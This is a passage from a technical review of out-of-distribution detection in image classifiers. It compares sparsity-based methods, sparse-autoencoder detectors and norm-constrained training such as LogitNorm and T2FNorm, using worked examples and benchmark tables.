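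Their theorem treats the nearest-neighbour distance as an estimate of how densely ID data fill a region. The estimated difference in density between ID and OOD regions is at least

(true difference) − C × ((k/N)^(1/m) + 1/√k),

where N is the number of training images, m is the number of dimensions and C is an unspecified constant. As m grows, (k/N)^(1/m) approaches 1 and the guarantee becomes weaker. But a very small m may discard the information that separates ID from OOD inputs, which reduces the true difference. The best number of dimensions should lie somewhere in between.

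The theorem explains the direction of the improvement better than its size. The DenseNet-101 in the main experiments has 342 units, and SNN used a quarter of them per class, about 86. With k = 20 and N = 50,000, the term (k/N)^(1/m) is 0.98 for 342 dimensions and 0.91 for 86, which is not a large change. A weaker guarantee also does not prove that detection is worse. The detector still measures distances with all 342 units, so the theorem applies only if training makes the features behave as though they had fewer dimensions. Ghosal and colleagues show that the final layer's weights became sparser as s fell, but sparser weights do not guarantee sparser features.

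The measured gains were much larger than this calculation suggests. The next table gives averages for CIFAR-100 over six OOD datasets.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 57.1% | 84.8% | 75.1% |
| DICE | 49.7% | 87.2% | 68.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, ordinary training | 47.2% | 85.3% | 75.1% |
| SNN | 31.3% | 90.8% | 75.6% |

SNN improved detection without reducing accuracy. For CIFAR-10, it lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 from 58.3% to 50.1% on near-OOD images and from 18.5% to 15.0% on far-OOD images. It also reduced FPR95 on all four OOD datasets for a ResNet-101 trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

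The benefit depends on the detector. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the average of a class, adjusting for how much features vary in each direction. SNN training reduced this detector's FPR95 from 44.6% to 34.7% on CIFAR-10, but only from 56.9% to 55.1% on CIFAR-100. If training only removed useless dimensions, one might expect a larger gain on CIFAR-100 too.

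Ghosal and colleagues also trained networks that selected a quarter of the units in other ways. These experiments are the paper's most useful for separating the effect of how many units are selected from the effect of which ones are.

| Units used for each class on CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47.2% | 85.3% |
| A random quarter | 42.2% | 85.0% |
| The quarter with the smallest contributions | 64.0% | 80.8% |
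| The quarter with the largest contributions | 31.3% | 90.8% |

Using a random quarter of the units lowered the FPR95 by 5 points but left the AUROC slightly worse. Choosing the units with the largest contributions instead lowered the FPR95 by another 11 points and raised the AUROC by almost 6 points. So most of the gain came from how the network selected its units. Sun and Li found the same when they pruned trained networks with DICE.

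Ghosal and colleagues then varied the share of units from 5% to 75%. Every setting beat the nearest-neighbour detector on the ordinary network. Detection was best at 25% and worse at 5%, as expected from the theorem. Restricting a network to too few dimensions can also cause dimensional collapse.

### An argument for using more of the weights

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, move sparsity in the opposite direction. They observe that a few large contributions dominate the predictions of an ordinary classifier, and argue that an OOD image which happens to trigger them will receive a confident prediction. Their method, SPCP, replaces each contribution c with

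min(c, λ)

during both training and testing. The cap λ follows a percentile of the contributions and changes as training proceeds.

Suppose a class has the contributions (5, 1, 0.5, 0.2) and the cap λ is 2. The cap reduces the logit from 6.7 to 3.7. Raising the first contribution no longer changes the logit, so the network can only increase its confidence by raising the other three. Over many training steps, this spreads the prediction across more units. ReAct applies its cap after training, so the network can't learn to use other units in response.

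Xu and Yang tested SPCP on OpenOOD with the energy score. The table gives AUROCs.

| ID dataset | OOD data | Ordinary training | SPCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 only | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.8% | 82.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.9% | 91.5% |

SPCP clearly improved detection on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, it did not affect the near-OOD AUROC and had little effect on the far-OOD AUROC, although the far-OOD FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 30.4%.

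SNN and SPCP both help, although SNN makes contributions sparser and SPCP makes them denser. These effects are compatible because SNN discards the smallest contributions and SPCP limits the largest. A class that relied on 86 units about equally and ignored the rest would satisfy both methods. Its contributions would be sparse in the strict sense because most of them would be zero, but no handful of units would dominate.

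The two methods also use different scores. The extreme activations that inflate an OOD image's energy score are less likely to cause errors in a nearest-neighbour detector, because they turn the image's feature vector away from those of the training images and so increase the distance. Concentration may therefore harm an energy detector more than a distance detector. Testing both scores on both kinds of network would show whether this explains the results.

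### Training with few weights

Weight sparsity matters mainly because networks with fewer weights need less memory and computation. Sparse training keeps most weights at zero from the start, and at regular intervals it removes some of the remaining weights and activates others. In *Embracing Unknown Step by Step*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how sparse training affects OOD detection. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the sparse-training method RigL and used the maximum softmax probability as the score. The last two columns show results for MOON, their remedy.

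| Weights set to zero | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC, MOON | Far-OOD AUROC, MOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.2% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 92.9% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| 95% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| 99% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 87.7% |

Without MOON, near-OOD detection improved very slightly between 80% and 90% sparsity, then declined, while far-OOD detection declined throughout. The nearest-neighbour detector's near-OOD AUROC also fell, from 90.3% at 80% sparsity to 83.0% at 99%, so the decline is not specific to softmax scores.

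Lei and colleagues suggest that the missing weights block many of the routes by which training could reach a reliable network. A simpler explanation is that a network with very few weights is a worse classifier. In their experiments with another sparse-training method, SET, ID accuracy fell from 94.0% at 80% sparsity to 92.6% at 95% and 87.6% at 99%. Accuracy and detection fell most sharply in the same range, so it is hard to attribute the drop in detection to sparsity itself.

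MOON gives the network an additional output for "unknown" and changes the loss for training images that it classifies wrongly. For these images, the loss is

−(1 + w / (1 + w × p_unknown)) × log p_correct,

where p_correct and p_unknown are the probabilities of the correct class and the unknown output, and w controls the strength of the change. Suppose w is 4 and the network assigns 0.2 to the correct class, 0.7 to a wrong class and 0.1 to "unknown". The loss is 6.2. Moving 0.4 from the wrong class to "unknown" lowers it to 3.8. The network can therefore reduce its loss by expressing doubt about a hard image, even if it cannot find the correct class. Lei and colleagues expect this doubt to carry over to OOD images, because in feature space these tend to resemble hard ID images.

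At the start of training, w is zero and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, because too much emphasis on errors this early would divert training from the easy images. After this early stage, w increases steadily. MOON also averages the weights of the networks saved at each epoch near the end of training.

MOON improved detection at every sparsity level, but extreme sparsity still hurt performance. At 99% sparsity, the network with MOON had a lower near-OOD AUROC than the network without it at 80%. Part of the benefit seems to come from averaging the weights, which is not specific to handling unknown inputs. Without averaging, ID accuracy at 99% sparsity fell from 89.7% to 85.4%.

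These results concern weights, not activations, so they do not show that sparse features harm detection, nor does DICE's success show that sparse features help.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Sparse autoencoders became popular for interpreting language models because they can break dense activations into parts that are easier to understand. In OOD detection, a sparse autoencoder takes the feature vector of a trained classifier as input, and the classifier's weights stay fixed.

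A Top-k sparse autoencoder processes a feature vector **a** in three steps:

1. It multiplies **a** by a learned matrix to obtain a list of numbers, usually longer than **a**.
2. It keeps the k largest numbers and sets all others to zero. The result is the sparse code **h**.
3. It multiplies **h** by a second learned matrix to reconstruct **a**.

For example, if the first step gives (0.2, 3, 1, −0.5, 2) and k is 2, the code is (0, 3, 0, 0, 2). Training reduces the squared difference between **a** and its reconstruction. Since the network can use only k code units per image, its error is lowest if each unit captures something that recurs in many images. Some units may never be in the top k, so researchers often add a second loss that trains these "dead" units to help with the reconstruction.

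Because k is the same for every image, the number of active code units can't distinguish ID from OOD inputs. A detector has to use which units are active and how strongly. Experiments with a Top-k autoencoder can therefore show whether a sparse code is a useful way to describe features, but not whether familiar images have sparser features.

### Comparing a code with its class

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained a Top-k autoencoder on the final feature vectors of a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The autoencoder turns each vector of 768 features into a code of 7,680 units, of which 128 are active. They averaged the codes of each class's training images to obtain a class activation profile. Related classes have similar profiles. The cosine similarity is 0.94 between the profiles of the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky, but 0.03 between those of the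 Shih-Tzu and the passenger car.

To score a test image, the method looks up the profile of the predicted class and selects the 15% of code units with the highest averages. It divides the image's activations on these units by their total, which gives shares P₁, P₂ and so on. It does the same for the profile, which gives shares Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The OOD score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

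P₁ log(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ log(P₂/Q₂) + …

If the class profile is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an image with shares (0.6, 0.4, 0) scores 0.22, and an image with shares (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) scores 0.63. The second image is more likely to be OOD because most of its activation is on the unit that matters least to the class.

The score ignores total activation, since (6, 4, 0) and (0.6, 0.4, 0) have the same shares. This discards a signal that Oh and colleagues had found. OOD images tended to activate the main units of their predicted class, but more weakly than ID images did.

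They also found that, when the code units are ordered by the class profile, the average ID image has a steep peak and the average OOD image has a flatter curve. The OOD curve could be flatter even if individual OOD codes are just as concentrated, because different OOD images may activate different units. For example, the codes (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) each have a single active unit, but their average is (1, 1, 1).

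*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) uses several layers instead of only the last. Its detector, SAID, has a separate autoencoder for each chosen layer. For each layer, SAID computes the cosine similarity between the image's code and the average code of the predicted class. It then averages the similarities and flags the image as OOD if the result is low. For the ViT-B/16, the codes have 2,048 units, with 128 or 384 active depending on the layer.

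Both studies used a ViT-B/16 and included the five OpenOOD test sets for ImageNet, so their results are roughly comparable. The table shows averages over these five sets. MDS is the Mahalanobis detector, and MDS++ is a version that first divides the feature vector by its length.

| Detector | Input | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | Logits | 88.5% | 72.4% |
| MDS | Dense features | 44.4% | 87.2% |
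| MDS++ | Dense features | 39.5% | 88.7% |
| Oh and colleagues | Sparse code, last layer | 41.0% | 87.3% |
| SAID | Sparse codes, several layers | 38.8% | 88.9% |

The sparse codes gave good results, but so did dense features. Oh and colleagues report the best average FPR95 in their main comparison, which did not include MDS++. When they tested MDS++ separately, it had a better average than their method on both metrics. SAID beat MDS++ by less than a point on each metric, but the two methods' figures come from different papers.

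Oh and colleagues' method had no clear advantage on other networks or datasets either. On a Swin transformer, its FPR95 was 43.6%, almost the same as the 43.9% of a method related to MDS. On a ViT-B/16 adapted to CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 45.4%, worse than that of several methods that use dense features, the best of which had 40.2%.

Karmacharya and colleagues also tested SAID on three datasets that look nothing like ImageNet: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and medical images of COVID-19. With these included, SAID's average AUROC on the ViT was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best alternative they tested. On a ResNet-50, SAID averaged 89.6%, just ahead of the next best method at 89.3%.

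The three easy datasets account for SAID's lead over the energy score on the ResNet-50. On the five OpenOOD sets alone, both methods average an AUROC of 84.0%, and on the SSB-hard set SAID reaches 64.3% against 72.1% for the energy score. Karmacharya and colleagues did not test SCALE, which reached 90.4% on the same network and datasets in Guglielmo and Masana's comparison.

### How much of this comes from sparsity?

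SAID's use of several layers, rather than its sparse code, may explain its results. Adding earlier layers improved its AUROC on every dataset. Textures were easiest to detect in an earlier layer, while the images in NINCO were easiest to detect in the last one. Karmacharya and colleagues also gave the earlier layers to the nearest-neighbour detector, which improved even more than SAID did, although SAID remained better overall. Earlier layers evidently contain useful information that a detector can extract without a sparse code.

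The scoring rule also matters, but the two studies disagree about cosine similarity. When Oh and colleagues replaced their score with it, the average FPR95 rose from 41.0% to 57.5%. Karmacharya and colleagues found it to be the best of the measures they tried. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the studies used different layers, trained their autoencoders differently, and had different proportions of active code units (1.7% in the first study and up to 19% in the second).

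Oh and colleagues did not apply a comparable score to the original dense features, so it is unclear whether their detector works because the code is sparse or because it compares each image with the average for its predicted class, a comparison that doesn't require an autoencoder.

A sparse code has the separate advantage that people can inspect it. For each code unit, Karmacharya and colleagues had an AI model describe what the images that activate it most strongly have in common. They then had the model check whether the descriptions of a test image's most active units fitted that image. The descriptions fitted ID images more often than OOD images, especially in later layers. Such descriptions can help someone understand why the detector rejected an image, even if sparsity did not improve detection.

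### Does any experiment vary feature sparsity alone?

None of these experiments isolates feature sparsity. Any method that changes how the classifier is trained can also change the length of its features, their redundancy and its accuracy. SNN's experiment with different shares of units comes closest. It keeps the architecture, training data and detector the same, and dividing by the L2 norm removes the direct effect of length. But it varies the number of contributions to each logit, and the network may respond by learning different features without making them sparser.

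Changing k in an autoencoder is a closer test because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Oh and colleagues tried values from 32 to 256 and found the lowest FPR95 at 128, with little change in AUROC. Karmacharya and colleagues found that detection improved as k increased and levelled off at about 448. In both studies, very sparse codes were worse than moderately sparse ones. The test is still imperfect because each value of k requires a new autoencoder, which learns different code units and reconstructs the features with different accuracy.

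Sparsity in the looser sense can be changed without training. If the features are never negative, every activation can be raised to a power and the vector rescaled to its original L2 norm. Squaring (3, 1) and rescaling gives about (3.14, 0.35). The norm and the ranking of the units stay the same, but the largest unit's share of the total activation rises from 75% to 90%. Running a detector with a range of powers would show how it responds to concentration at a fixed norm, which neither a sparsity loss nor an autoencoder can establish.

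## What happens when norms are constrained during training?

The training methods in the previous section aim at sparsity and may also change feature norms. Other methods constrain norms directly by dividing the logits or features by their norm during training. They then use the undivided values to detect OOD inputs. This works well on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, it has helped networks trained on CIFAR-10 but has mostly not helped networks trained on more classes.

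### Why cross-entropy lengthens the logits

Suppose class A is correct and its logit is already twice as large as class B's. The table shows what happens as the logit vector gets longer without changing direction.

| Logits (A, B) | Probability of A | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 73% | 0.31 |
| (4, 2) | 88% | 0.13 |
| (20, 10) | over 99.99% | 0.00005 |

All three vectors give the same prediction, so the extra length increases confidence but not accuracy. The loss still falls with each increase in length but never reaches zero, so there is always some pressure to lengthen the vector. Misclassified training images have the opposite effect, but few remain late in training.

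In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue that this growth is a cause of overconfidence on OOD inputs. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average logit norm rose during training for both house numbers and CIFAR-10 images, reaching 10.9 and 12.8 respectively. Logit vectors this long usually produce a softmax probability close to one whatever the image shows, and the norms are too similar to separate the two groups well.

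### LogitNorm takes length out of the loss

Wei and colleagues' remedy, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their L2 norm before computing the cross-entropy loss. With logits **z** and correct class y, the loss is

−log( exp(z_y / (τ‖**z**‖)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / (τ‖**z**‖)) ).

The constant τ is called the temperature. With τ = 1, the vectors (2, 1), (4, 2) and (20, 10) all give class A a probability of 61%, so the network can lower the loss only by changing the vector's direction, not its length. With two classes, the best direction is (1, −1), which gives 80%.

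That maximum is a problem, and it gets worse with more classes. For K classes and a fixed length of 1/τ, the best vector has one high logit and K − 1 equal low ones, and the probability of the correct class is

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−√(K/(K − 1)) / τ)).

For ten classes and τ = 1, the highest possible probability for the correct class is only 24%, so even a perfect classifier would have a loss of 1.42. Wei and colleagues give a looser lower bound of 0.80, which assumes that the correct logit can be 1 while all the others are −1, although such a vector would be longer than allowed. Both calculations favor a small τ. With τ = 0.04, the value used for CIFAR-10, the lowest possible loss is practically zero. The drawback of such a small τ is that the direction of (2, 1) already gives a probability above 99.99%, so improving that direction would barely reduce the loss.

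Wei and colleagues chose τ by testing detection on random noise, which meant training a separate network for each candidate value. They measured detection on six OOD datasets, using the raw logits. The FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability fell from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. The gains on CIFAR-100 were uneven. The FPR95 fell from 67.9% to 13.9% for one set of cropped scenes, but only from 81.1% to 80.2% for photographs of places. The six datasets contained textures, house numbers and scenes, and none was near-OOD by the later OpenOOD definition, so the experiment did not test whether LogitNorm helps with the harder cases.

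### How can length stay informative if training ignores it?

LogitNorm divides the network's output vector by its length when computing the training loss. Wei and colleagues skip this division when they compute the detection score, so length can still affect the score. Because training no longer increases the length to gain confidence, the length can depend more on how strongly an image activates the units that the network has learned to use. An unfamiliar image may activate them only weakly.

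The measured norms fit this description. After LogitNorm training, the average logit norm was 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for house numbers, a ratio of 3.0 instead of 1.2. By the formula above, a ten-class logit vector of length 0.49 cannot give any class a probability above 16%. This explains why the softmax scores of most OOD images were close to 10%, the score when all ten classes are equally probable.

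None of this proves that OOD inputs must have shorter vectors. A network could reach the same loss with long vectors for unfamiliar images, because the loss contains no information about them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their theory explains why cross-entropy lengthens the logits but not why LogitNorm improves detection.

The short vectors also affect the energy score. When all the logits are small, this score depends mostly on their average instead of their maximum. For example, the logits (0.3, 0.3) have a higher energy score than (0.5, −0.5), 0.99 against 0.81, although only the second pair favours a class. If both pairs are ten times as large, the order reverses, with scores of 3.7 and 5.0. Wei and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the logits by 10 for CIFAR-10 and by 100 for CIFAR-100 inside the energy score. Even so, FPR95 improved less with the energy score than with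 the softmax score, falling from 26.8% to 19.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.9% to 65.5% on CIFAR-100.

### Why not simply penalise long vectors?

A more obvious way to control length is to add a penalty, λ‖**z**‖, to the ordinary loss. Wei and colleagues tried this on the same network. The table shows norms for CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, and detection results averaged over all six OOD datasets.

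| Training | ID logit norm | OOD logit norm | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% | 91.6% |
| Cross-entropy with penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% | 96.9% |

The penalty made the logits almost as short as LogitNorm did, but it shortened ID and OOD vectors by about the same factor, and detection got worse. Short vectors are not enough because detection depends on a difference in length between ID and OOD vectors, which the penalty does not encourage. The penalty also works against the cross-entropy term, which still favors longer vectors, and Wei and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge when λ was large.

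Penalizing the feature norm did little better in a test in *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023). The penalty reduced the average norms from 11.8 to 3.0 for ID images and from 10.3 to 2.8 for OOD images, but the AUROC also fell, from 90.7% to 89.1%. These figures need some caution because the baseline norms match those the paper gives elsewhere for CIFAR-100, while the detection results match those for CIFAR-10.

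One could instead penalise only the norms of OOD features. *GEODE* (2026) describes a version that creates synthetic OOD features during training and pushes their norms towards zero. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability by 3.8 points but lowered that of a nearest-neighbour detector by 0.3, and it ruined scores based on norms or Euclidean distances. The nearest-neighbour detector got worse because the penalty drags features that lie close to a class to the origin, which distorts the local distances the detector uses. The failure of the norm-based scores is more surprising, since the penalty encourages the small OOD norms they rely on. Perhaps the network learns to produce small norms only for the synthetic features.

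### Normalising features, but not for detection

T2FNorm, the method of Regmi and colleagues, moves the division one step earlier. During training it replaces the feature vector **a** with

**a** / (τ‖**a**‖), with τ = 0.1,

so every image reaches the final layer with a feature vector of length 10. The network classifies new images in the same way. To decide whether an image is OOD, however, it uses **a**/τ, which keeps the differences in length.

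Suppose an ID image has the features (0.8, 0.4), an OOD image has (0.16, 0.08), and each feature is the logit of one class. The two vectors point in the same direction, but the first is five times as long.

| Features used for scoring | Logits, ID image | Logits, OOD image | Maximum softmax probability, ID | Maximum softmax probability, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | (8.9, 4.5) | (8.9, 4.5) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
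| Not normalised | (8, 4) | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Normalising the features before scoring makes the OOD image indistinguishable from the ID image. This does not harm classification, because rescaling the features leaves the order of the logits essentially unchanged, as with SCALE.

Real ID and OOD images also differ in direction, so normalisation removes only part of the signal. When Regmi and colleagues scored normalised features on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 48.7%. Their figures for the nine OOD datasets imply that AUROC fell from 96.5% to 92.7%, still above an ordinary network's 90.7%. Keeping the length helped most with images that look nothing like the training data. It cut the FPR95 from 44.1% to 3.1% for handwritten digits, but only from 60.8% to 45.3% for CIFAR-100, the nearest of the nine datasets.

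The separation in length was large. The next table gives average feature norms in a ResNet-18, again with house numbers as the OOD images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ID norm | CIFAR-10, OOD norm | CIFAR-100, ID norm | CIFAR-100, OOD norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 11.83 | 10.32 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 1.63 | 1.21 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

With T2FNorm, ID features were six times as long as OOD features on CIFAR-10 and nearly three times as long on CIFAR-100. Regmi and colleagues observe that the ID norms are close to 1 and conclude that ID features lie near the surface of a sphere of radius 1 even before normalisation. The loss does not favour a norm of 1, since it is the same for a raw feature vector of length 1 or 100. The observed norm may simply reflect their training settings.

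Detection improved with every score in their main comparison. These are FPR95 values for the ResNet-18, averaged over nine OOD datasets.

| ID dataset | Score | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | 53.4% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy score | 37.7% | 37.0% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | DICE | 54.5% | 27.6% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax probability | 78.9% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
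| CIFAR-100 | Energy score | 77.6% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | DICE | 76.7% | 68.6% | 64.9% |

T2FNorm's advantage over LogitNorm is small with the softmax score and large with the energy score. Some of the advantage with the energy score probably comes from the scale of the logits. T2FNorm multiplies the features by ten before scoring, while Regmi and colleagues describe their energy score as having no parameters, which suggests that they did not rescale LogitNorm's small logits. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they report an FPR95 of 54.9% for LogitNorm with the energy score. Wei and colleagues, who rescaled the logits, report 19.1% for the same architecture. The two papers used different OOD datasets, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

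The position of the normalisation was critical. Applying it after any of the first three groups of blocks in the ResNet-18, instead of the fourth, gave an FPR95 between 80.7% and 96.6%, much worse than ordinary training. The type of norm mattered less, with an FPR95 of 24.0% when dividing by the L1 norm and 19.7% for the L2 norm. All these experiments used the small images of the CIFAR datasets, and Regmi and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to higher resolutions.

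### Did the features become sparser?

In the 2024 version of the paper, Regmi and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages dense features and that their normalisation removes this incentive. But they do not report the share of active units, the Hoyer measure or any other measure of feature sparsity, so the claim remains untested.

The T2FNorm paper offers two kinds of indirect evidence. One is a picture showing that activations for randomly chosen OOD images are much weaker with T2FNorm than with the other methods. But weak activations are not necessarily sparse, because the short OOD vectors could be scaled-down versions of the vectors produced without T2FNorm.

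The other evidence comes from the final layer's weights. On CIFAR-10, the average positive weight was 0.283 with T2FNorm, 0.107 with cross-entropy and 0.032 with LogitNorm. The average negative weight was −0.072 with T2FNorm and −0.056 with cross-entropy, and the average of all the weights was about zero with both. These averages imply that about 20% of the weights were positive with T2FNorm, compared with 34% with cross-entropy. Each class therefore seems to have fewer units supporting it, each with a larger weight. This resembles what DICE tries to achieve by pruning, although the change is in the weights rather than the features.

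### Using the norm itself as the score

*Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) proposed nearly the same training method at about the same time. It also normalises the features only inside the classifier, but uses no temperature, and its detection score is the norm of the raw feature vector.

One proposed explanation for why the norm becomes informative involves neural collapse. The ideal solution to cross-entropy training gives the features of every class the same length, which is part of neural collapse. An ordinary network can approach this solution by producing similar norms for all inputs, but such norms carry little information about individual images. Normalisation makes the lengths equal automatically, so the network no longer has to produce similar norms.

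The second part of the explanation is that the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector is always at right angles to that vector, because the loss does not depend on its length. A step at right angles makes a vector longer. For example, a step of length 1 takes (3, 4) to (2.2, 4.6), which increases the length from 5 to 5.1. Feature vectors that are updated often should therefore grow long, although weight decay works against this growth. Haas and colleagues suggest that these vectors belong to images with common features, because such features occur in many training batches and so receive more updates.

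As a test, they grouped training images by their final norm and measured how far the features had moved between successive epochs. The images with the largest norms had moved most, but only in the network trained with normalisation. The test is partly circular because it sums squared distances between raw feature vectors, and a vector of length 40 moves eight times as far as one of length 5 when both turn by the same angle.

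T2FNorm's results also suggest that growth in norms does not fully explain the separation between ID and OOD images. Many of the norms that Haas and colleagues measured were above 20, whereas T2FNorm reduced the average ID norm from 6.16 to 0.90. Both methods separated ID from OOD images well, and both gave ID images larger norms, whether norms rose or fell overall.

The next table gives the AUROC of the feature norm for several networks, with and without normalisation during training.

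| Training data and network | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, normalised | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.8% | 97.4% | 81.0% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 98.6% | 77.7% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10, compact transformer | 62.2% | 92.0% | 70.9% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 88.4% | 82.2% | 85.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 65.7% | 85.4% | 63.5% | 62.0% |
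| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 68.5% | 85.9% | 66.2% | 64.8% |

Normalisation improved every CIFAR-10 result. With Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it made house numbers much easier to detect but CIFAR-100 images slightly harder. It also lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 46.5% to 39.9%, so the network may have learned features that are worse at telling similar objects apart.

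### From length to distance from the decision boundaries

Ding and colleagues trace LogitNorm's weaknesses to the quantity it divides by. They first relate the length of the logits to the length of the features. If σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the weight matrix W, they state that

σ_min‖**a**‖ − ‖**b**‖ ≤ ‖**z**‖ ≤ σ_max‖**a**‖ + ‖**b**‖.

The length of the bias vector was only 2% to 4% of σ_max in their networks, so it hardly matters. If the singular values are also similar to each other, the logit norm is roughly proportional to the feature norm, and LogitNorm in effect divides the logits by the feature norm.

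The upper bound always holds, but the lower bound can fail when a network has more features than classes. As the toy classifier showed, a feature vector with a large norm then produces logits of zero if the classifier gives zero weight to the vector's active units. Ding and colleagues' measurements therefore support the approximation better than their proof does.

Ding and colleagues then compare how features vary in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. With LogitNorm, many singular values of the feature covariance matrix are close to zero, a sign of dimensional collapse. In a second experiment, they train a network with only two features so they can plot them, and the features of house-number images gather near the origin. They argue that LogitNorm encourages both patterns and that the directions lost in the collapse could have been useful to other detectors.

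The plot of singular values is good evidence that the features occupy fewer directions, but weaker evidence that this is harmful, since nine directions are enough to separate ten classes. The loss itself also does not pull features towards the origin, because its value does not depend on their length.

Ding and colleagues' alternative, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the feature vector to the decision boundaries. The boundary between two classes consists of the points where their logits are equal. If p is the predicted class and **w**ᵢ is the row of weights for class i, the divisor is

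D(**a**) = average over all i ≠ p of |z_p − zᵢ| / ‖**w**_p − **w**ᵢ‖.

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy applied to **z**/D(**a**). Doubling all the weights doubles the logits but leaves the distances unchanged, so larger weights make the probabilities sharper. Training can therefore adjust the sharpness through the weights, which may be why the method has no temperature to tune.

Take two classes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), no bias, and two images of class A. LogitNorm uses τ = 1 here.

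| Features | Length | Distance to boundary | Probability of A, LogitNorm | Probability of A, ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 73% | 80% |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.71 | 55% | 80% |

The second vector is longer but much closer to the boundary, so which image is safer depends on the measure. With two classes, the difference between the logits is proportional to the distance to the boundary, so their ratio in the last column is always the same, here 1.41. The loss then depends on which side of the boundary an image lies but not on how far away it is, so a two-class network could not learn useful features from it.

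With three or more classes, the relative distances to the boundaries matter. If there is a third class and each class has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0 on the others, the features (4, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 0) have the same average distance, 2.12. The first is equally far from both boundaries and gives class A a probability of 67%. The second is close to one boundary and far from the other, and gives 58%. ELogitNorm therefore rewards features that are similarly far from all the competing classes. Ding and colleagues' experiments used datasets with at least ten classes, so the two-class problem did not arise.

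According to Ding and colleagues, the new divisor also prevents the collapse. LogitNorm's divisor is zero only at the origin, whereas ELogitNorm's is zero throughout the space where the predicted class ties with all the others, which has 503 dimensions for 512 features and ten classes. Ding and colleagues believe that training favours the region where the divisor is smallest, but they do not prove this. The measured singular values support their conclusion, since they were spread more evenly with ELogitNorm than with LogitNorm.

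### Better on far-OOD images, mixed on near-OOD images

Ding and colleagues tested the three losses on OpenOOD. The next table gives AUROCs for the maximum softmax probability, with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets.

| ID dataset | OOD data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
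| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

Both methods improved far-OOD detection on all four datasets. On near-OOD images, LogitNorm did worse than ordinary training on every dataset except CIFAR-10. ELogitNorm made up part of that drop on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and it beat ordinary training by 0.9 points on ImageNet-1K. Its lead over LogitNorm on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 may not be real, because the paper reports an average of 92.9%, but its figures for the two individual datasets average 92.4%.

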